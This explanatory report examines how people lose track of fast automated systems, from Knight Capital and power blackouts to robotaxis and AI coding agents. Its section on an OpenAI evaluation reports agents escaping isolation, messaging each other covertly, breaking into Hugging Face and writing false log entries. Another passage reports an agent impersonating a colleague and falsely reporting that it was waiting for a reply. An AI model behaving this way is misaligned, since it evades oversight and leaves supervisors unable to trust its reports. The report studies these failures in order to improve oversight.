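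### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. To join a new trading programme, the company installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested Power Peg since.

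When the market opened at 9:30 AM, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer received the count of completed trades. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

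These positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced it. Knight had not connected the limit to any such control. Its monitoring screen did not give alerts or display the limits, and its reports became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account when the market opened. But the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. The router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

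The trouble came from the one server that had missed the update. The technicians suspected the new code, which was reasonable because a system that fails just after an update often fails because of it. To fix the problem, they removed the code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and orders arriving there began to trigger Power Peg as well. If they had removed it from a single server first, they might have seen the fault appear there and left the other six alone.

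Knight had also received a warning that left much more time to respond. From about 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The word "disabled" may not have sounded urgent even to someone who did, but an engineer who wondered why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors would have had over an hour to find out.

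### What awareness could have changed

To separate a lack of awareness from a lack of time, one can imagine an operator who suddenly learns everything about the system at a given moment. If no control available to that operator would work in time, better awareness at that moment could not have prevented the harm. In Spain, the answer depends on the control:

| Control | Time it needed | Latest useful start, to take effect by 12:32 |
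|---|---|---|
| Starting the gas plant in the south | 90 minutes | About 11:00 |
| Connecting several reactors by hand | A few minutes | Shortly before 12:30 |
| Equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically | Less than a second | 12:32 |

Even with perfect knowledge, the controllers could have done almost nothing in the last 38 seconds. Knowing at 12:24 that the voltage was about to climb could still have helped, because a controller might have left the last reactors on and accepted a brief dip, or reconnected the others sooner. According to Power Magazine, ENTSO-E's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but this does not prove that the five missing reactors would have been enough.

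The controllers could have known that connecting lines and reducing exports would raise the voltage. But pv magazine reports that they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what plants were supplying. In Pew's terms, knowledge of that gap was part of ideal awareness but not of the awareness they could have achieved with their equipment.

Awareness mattered much more at Tempe. The brake pedal and steering wheel would have worked if the operator had been looking at the road a few seconds earlier. The operator looked up with one second left, which was too late to stop the car.

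Knight's staff knew soon after 9:30 that something was badly wrong, but not what was causing it. They could have limited the damage anyway by disconnecting the router, which would have stopped the orders whichever server was at fault. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a late stop could have saved a great deal. But disconnecting would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, and Knight had no procedures to guide staff through that decision.

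## Supervising many machines and AI agents at once

Knight's staff had one router to stop, but people who supervise a fleet of vehicles or a group of AI agents also have to divide their attention, so a machine that needs help may have to wait. An operator who usually copes easily can fall far behind when many machines need help at once.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is engineers' term for the number of machines one person can supervise. The usual estimate uses two averages. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

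fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help. The fan-out is (19 + 1) ÷ 1, or 20 robots. The operator spends a minute with each and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This leaves the operator no spare time at all. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, cite research suggesting that such work should take up at most 70% of an operator's time, which would reduce the number to 14. The estimate also ignores waiting. A robot waits while the operator helps another one, and it waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. Adding both waits gives:

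fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait before the operator notices) + 1

If a robot spends an average of one minute in the queue and two minutes unnoticed, the fan-out is 19 ÷ 4 + 1, or 5.75, so one person can handle five robots instead of 20. The waits also get longer as the fleet grows, so designers can't assume that waits measured with three robots will be the same with ten.

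Mitchell and colleagues studied operators who each supervised four simulated military drones. Most of the time drones spent waiting was due to operators not realising that a drone needed them. The team also compared four kinds of computer assistance. One predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them, but it led to the worst performance because operators tried to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed. Performance was best on several measures when the computer acted unless the operator objected, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake.

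The Patriot air defence system had a similar automatic mode in 2003, which gave operators about 15 seconds to reject a decision to fire. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan link problems in this mode to incidents in which Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

In one experiment, operators did markedly worse with 16 missiles to supervise than with 8 or 12, and studies of air traffic control reportedly found a similar limit. Sixteen is not a general limit for human supervisors, because in both cases the vehicles largely flew themselves. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, would be lower for machines that needed help more often.

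### When every machine asks at once

A robot that calls for help doesn't have to wait for the operator to notice it, but it still has to wait if the operator is helping another robot. Suppose one operator supervises ten of the delivery robots, which takes up half the operator's time. If the robots get into trouble independently, each has about a one-in-20 chance of calling in any given minute, and the chance that all ten call in the same minute is about one in ten trillion.

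A flooded street could make all ten robots call the operator at once. The last robot would wait nine minutes for help. If a robot can safely wait only two minutes, seven of the ten would wait too long. Averages from an ordinary month would not show this risk.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. It eventually suspended the service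 and told the cars to pull over.

The city reports more serious consequences. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though this figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only about 3,000 vehicles in all its cities two months later.

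Waymo's explanation is plausible. Its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), also thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited. The 7,000 crossings are only the successes, so they don't show how often the system broke down.

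Two months after the power cut, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. This ratio could be reasonable on a normal day, because if a request takes 30 seconds, the simple formula requires each car to run for only 21 minutes between requests. Checking this would require data on how often the cars need help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

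More staff would have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the streets. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who handles one car's request at a time may not know which car has to move first.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests for remote assistance. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, which is safe only if the cars were usually right without it. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2005 drone study, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the episode showed that companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated.

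### How people oversee AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The person in charge can approve each step, watch the agent work, or check the result. Most research on how people choose among these options is about software developers, who adopted agents early.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Some found it easier to stop an agent and start again than to correct it partway through.

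The developers put more effort into the beginning and end of a task. Before starting, they wrote instructions, discussed a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the code, and how carefully they did so depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger product, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

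Reviewing the code was hard because the developers had not written it. One spent quite a while working out how the code worked just to change a font size. To save time, developers often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts fail if the agent departs from the plan or the tests miss a fault.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews may reflect one company's habits. The developers also gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch, so their approach may not suit agents that run for hours.

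*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. The survey does not show whether checking in at milestones would catch the bugs they feared.

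Organisations also rely heavily on people to check agents' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that human checking was the most common way to evaluate agents, followed by having an AI model judge the results. Human checking was somewhat more common for agents in actual use than in the full sample, which included prototypes. These findings show how many teams use human checkers but give little indication of how many errors the checkers find.

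Much larger samples come from the companies that make the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. Blockchain News summarizes how users changed with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions were all approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% (after about 750 sessions) |
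| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom and also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. But they may also have given it longer or harder tasks, with more reasons to interrupt. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing this setting once they knew the product. The figures don't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

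### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another may stop paying close attention to each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By August 2026, Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

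People can approve nearly every request without being careless. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers, who were told only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

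The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a program checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The program let through only six of the commands that people rejected, so using both would have stopped 943.

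Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers with something to lose might be more careful. Low stakes don't easily explain the drop during the session, since the stakes were low from the start. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and if so, the drop partly reflects a change in which testers were still being counted.

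Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions, so the same people who approve nearly every command will still say no when asked about the task as a whole. Plans come up less often, and rejecting one can save a lot of wasted work. Users may reject a plan because of taste or cost, so the 39% isn't evidence that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

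### Do agents wear out their supervisors?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems make each other worse. An agent can act in too many ways for anyone to test them all in advance, and checking only its final output misses some errors, so someone has to supervise it while it works. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval.

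In addition to their argument about overload, Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over work get less practice at judging it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983, and they have little reason to stay alert when an agent rarely needs help. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so poor supervision could let the current model make mistakes and also make the next one worse. They conclude that current ways of building and using agents undermine the human supervision that the agents need.

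The tester experiment strongly supports the claim about repeated approval. The evidence for long-term loss of skill is weaker, and much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as an early study of brain activity in people who write essays with a language model. The paper also relies on an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote. The developers in that study felt distant from code they had not written, but a single interview can't show whether a person's judgement is getting worse.

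In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupt agents more often than new users do, which partly contradicts the idea that experience simply makes people passive. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually capable or interested from the start, so the data don't rule out others becoming more passive. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that approving every step wears out people's attention, which they may use better at a few well-chosen points.

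Whether that catches enough mistakes depends on where in a run they occur. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. The error typically began 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the error would start around step 18 and become visible around step 85.

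In a case from one paper, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. Instead of finding Turner's account, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have had little reason to look further.

Early checks could therefore save a lot of time, but approving the plan is not enough, because more errors began while an agent was carrying out an action (34 of the 95 runs) than while it was planning or choosing what to do (24 runs). In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it.

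A person might have done better, but would have had to find the clue among everything else in the record. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often similar clues appear in successful runs. An AI model classified the errors and rated its confidence as high in fewer than half of the cases.

Another approach is to show people the state of the task instead of the agent's steps. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a screen that lists what should change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. In an experiment, 37 people used both this screen and an ordinary chat with the agent. With the screen, they felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more. But the agent performed identically in both conditions, so the extra trust is not necessarily a good thing.

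In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and warned against assuming that a system has human oversight just because an operator is present. They did not assess whether operators could actually supervise military AI agents, because that would require experiments with people, which their review did not cover.

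### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, far too many for anyone to approve each action. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

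Many of the agents had got stuck for the same reason. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. As with the robotaxis at the dark traffic lights, many machines needed help at once, but the agents turned to each other instead of a person.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before they understood it. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

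| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and left messages for each other | An internal team saw both |
| June 26 to 27 | Gained administrator access to a shared software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the evaluation continued |
| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded the service until it failed, then started a new message board after the repair | The security team rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
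| July 10 to 12 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 13 to 19 | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on July 19 led staff to investigate and begin stopping the runs |
| July 20 | | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The July 19 alert came eight days after the agents first took control of a Hugging Face server and about seven weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI wrote that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the outage by rebuilding the service, which happened to erase the board, a visible sign of the deeper problem.

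The agents' recorded reasoning showed what they were doing, and one agent noted that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope". But the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute around the clock. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost five 40-hour weeks to read them all, not counting the agents' reasoning.

OpenAI later searched its older records with improved monitoring tools and found that unauthorized communication had been increasing during training. OpenAI had improved those tools using what it learned from the incident, so the search doesn't show what its monitoring would have caught in June.

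Reconstructing the events was also difficult. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made as experiments. Those they found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden changes.

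The investigators did not have time to read the transcripts themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an obviously deceptive act was malicious. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied but was not confident it would have noticed. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

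## How institutions lose track of fast systems

An organisation can lose track of a system even when each employee understands their own part of it. The leaders of OpenAI's response to the July outage, for example, did not know what another team had already seen. Employees have different information, some of it more recent than the rest, and someone has to combine it in time to act.

### How accurate reports add up to a wrong picture

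Suppose a factory manager wants to know how much water is in reserve in two tanks. Tank A's operator sends in a reading at 9:00. At 9:30 the operators pump 300 cubic metres from tank A to tank B, and at 10:00 tank B's operator sends in a reading.

| Cubic metres of water | At 9:00 | At 10:00 | The manager's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank A | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Tank B | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 800 |

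Both operators reported correctly, but the manager counted the same 300 cubic metres twice. If the supply then fails and the factory uses 100 cubic metres an hour, the manager will expect the water to last eight hours when it will last five. Rechecking each reading would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the manager would have to notice that the readings were taken at different times and know about the transfer.

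Reports get older as they move up an organization. Suppose a factory operator writes a log entry every hour, a supervisor summarizes the log every eight hours, and the manager reads the summaries once a day. An event waits half of each interval on average, so the manager hears about it 16.5 hours later, or 33 hours later at worst. Warnings can also get lost along the way. If each of the three steps preserves a true warning 80% of the time, only about half of them reach the manager. Some summarizing is unavoidable because the manager can't read every log entry, but it often leaves the person with the authority to shut down the factory with the oldest information.

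### The silent alarms in Ohio

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. It left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

Four organisations each had part of the information. FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring one. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, which meant it monitored a wider region and was supposed to warn utilities of danger. PJM was AEP's reliability coordinator.

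Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software got stuck while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and operators received no more alarms. Most of the computer system kept collecting accurate data, so an operator who looked up a particular power line could still have seen its true state. But the system had no alert to warn operators that the alarms had failed, and they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

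The main server failed at 14:41. Automation moved the stuck program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally updated every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The pens on several wall charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server and confirmed that its programs were running. The alarm program was running too, but it was still stuck. The computer staff did not tell the control room about the failures or ask whether the alarms worked. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42, about an hour after the first server failure.

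A long silence can be evidence of a broken alarm. Suppose a control room gets an alarm every ten minutes on average, at random times, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the alarm system is dead during any given hour. If the system works, the chance of a silent hour is only 0.25%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is dead after a silent hour is therefore 29%, which would easily justify a test. But an operator who is busy with other work may not notice that the alarms have stopped.

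### Callers who knew more than the control room

Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three major power lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. None of the lines was carrying more than its emergency limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

| Time | What happened | Who had evidence of it | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line disconnected briefly and reconnected | AEP, which called at 14:32 | They saw no sign of it |
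| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line failed | MISO's computers, which showed only that some switches had changed position | Probably nothing until after the blackout |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line failed | A tree-trimming crew that saw it, and MISO, which called at 15:36 about an overload | They knew by 15:56 |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line failed for good | AEP, which called at 15:45 | They accepted that it was out |

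FirstEnergy's alarm system was broken when AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the first event, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. This misled AEP, which decided a minute later to treat its own equipment's correct record as a "fluke".

The tree crew's report reached the control room at 15:45, but it named the wrong line. The operator looked up that line and saw power flowing through it, so a true warning appeared false. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called repeatedly about voltage spikes, saying in one call, "I know something ain't right". At 15:56, someone at FirstEnergy still thought the trouble was elsewhere and said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

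The callers were using different instruments in different places, so their warnings were much stronger together than separately. But FirstEnergy's operators rarely told each other what they heard. The operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the one responsible for power lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but someone might have seen it at the time if the company had kept a shared log.

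### The coordinator's missing analysis

MISO should have been able to see the pattern from outside. Its state estimator, a program that normally ran every five minutes, turned raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. A second program predicted what would happen if another line failed.

At 12:15 the state estimator began giving unreliable results because it lacked the correct status of one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the problem and fixed it by about 13:00, but forgot to switch the runs back on before going to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40 that they were still off. By then another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had failed in PJM's area, and MISO's software still treated it as working.

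Losing the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, but it kept MISO's calculations from matching the measurements, so MISO could not assess FirstEnergy's grid. The line's owner had not posted the failure in the industry's shared database, which some companies updated only once a day, so MISO staff found nothing when they checked it. When an engineer suggested at 15:09 that the line was out, an operator mistakenly said it was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption. A call to PJM then confirmed that the line was out.

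MISO got a correct analysis at 15:41, the same minute that FirstEnergy lost its third major line. MISO's tools were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04. Two minutes later, another line, Sammis-Star, failed and started the uncontrollable cascade.

According to the task force, FirstEnergy's grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures at 15:05. That left an hour in which better information might have helped. The investigators' simulations suggest that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the wider blackout. But FirstEnergy had no automatic system there for doing this and could disconnect few customers remotely. It may already have been too late by 15:46, when people began to realise how serious the problem was.

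The task force listed "inadequate situational awareness" at FirstEnergy as one of four groups of causes. Unlike the reports that Dekker criticized, its report also named what was missing, such as a procedure for telling operators when their monitoring tools had failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, went further. It rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. This directs attention to things a company can fix, although the stuck software is still needed to explain why the operators did nothing.

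### Minutes of trading, months of reconstruction

FirstEnergy's data were mostly available while the trouble was developing, but regulators needed months to assemble the data on the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes that afternoon and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes, then returned to $39.51 within another minute.

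Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that during the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell further and further behind. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reporting. The researchers called these findings preliminary.

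The SEC, which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, had to work out what had happened. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw (2023) recalled in *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* that in the first ten days, SEC staff gathered data on more than 19 billion traded shares. Thomases reports in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators had to combine separate audit trails that did not match and were sometimes inaccurate or inaccessible.

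The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to May 18 and the final ones to September 30. The full reconstruction of a fall that lasted about five minutes therefore took 147 days.

### The explanation and the dispute over it

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' explanation. At 2:32 PM, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

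High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the initial buyers of the contracts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes how trading volume then rose and the program responded by selling more. In effect, heavy trading counted as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But volume can also rise when traders pass contracts around quickly and few want to keep them. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

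CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts the program sold were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. These figures don't show that the sale was harmless, because the program was designed to produce a share of just under 9%. It is more useful to compare the sale with the number of contracts that short-term traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the traders who acted as go-betweens never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied.

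They also found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their usual pattern when prices collapsed. This is evidence against the idea that those firms suddenly changed their behavior, although their usual trading could still make such a fall worse. The official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the paper is not fully independent support for the regulators' account.

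In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. His alleged orders were far from the current price, and Aldrich and colleagues found that such orders had almost no effect on later prices. They therefore thought it highly unlikely that the alleged spoofing had caused the crash. Their simulation supported the regulators' account, but they acknowledged that other explanations could fit the data. Researchers cannot rerun the day, and they do not have the code of the trading programs involved.

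In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen instead emphasize a possible breakdown in trading across markets. Traders normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one. If this trading broke down, the large seller would have had to rely on buyers in a single market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

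Researchers even disagreed about what kind of orders the seller had placed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders designed to trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which are designed to trade immediately. The large sale is the best-supported trigger, but it is a weaker explanation for why the market was so fragile.

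### The audit trail that followed

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of stock and options trading. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) describes its requirements and later history. Exchanges and brokers must record every order from its creation to its cancellation or completion, using synchronized clocks and codes that identify the people behind it. This lets regulators line up events that different firms recorded.

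Building the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took much longer than reconstructing the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the industry's plan in 2016. In 2019 the organisations building the CAT chose a new company to run it. In September 2023 Crenshaw said it was still not fully in place. The SEC (2026) now describes it as implemented, but opened a comprehensive review of it in April. The law firm Katten Muchin Rosenman puts the annual cost at more than $248 million, compared with an original estimate of $55.8 million, and notes that the SEC is asking whether to abolish it. In *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, written for the advocacy group Better Markets, Schiffrin (2025) argues for keeping it because regulators lacked the tools and data they needed in 2010.

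The audit trail would probably make another reconstruction much faster, but it cannot help anyone during a crash because firms have until 8:00 AM the next trading day to submit their data, more than 17 hours after an event at 2:45 PM. The audit trail also does not cover futures. The CFTC gets detailed E-mini records from the exchange, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine two agencies' data.

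### Records that never existed in Spain and Portugal

Some of the data that investigators of the 2025 Iberian blackout needed did not exist, so combining databases was not enough. According to pv magazine, local distribution network operators had no actual production data from generators smaller than one megawatt, most of which were rooftop solar panels. Many of these generators switching off together can have a large effect on a national grid, even though one alone has almost none.

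Several owners of generating plants could not explain why their equipment had disconnected before the blackout, because they had no fault records. Two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined figures for many installations, which can show how much power was lost but not why a particular unit switched off. The expert panel never established the cause of some disconnections.

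The lack of individual records limits what anyone can learn from the blackout. Some of the missing generators may have switched off because their voltage had reached the legal limit, and others because someone had set the limit too low. Better voltage control would help the first group, while the second would need an inspection of the settings. Investigators cannot tell how many generators belong to each group. The panel recommended standard data collection for future incidents.

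### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are built into systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

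Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage both unexpected interactions and tight coupling well. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, because improvising in one place may make things worse in another.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged this by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. The carrier crews could switch between the two styles. Officers gave orders through the usual hierarchy in quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing every minute or so, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews also checked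 each other's work constantly and treated small errors as worth reporting.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records, so it is hard to know whether these habits made them safe. Other organisations might have the same habits and still have accidents. An aircraft carrier can also send a plane round for another landing attempt, so its operations may be less tightly coupled than they look.

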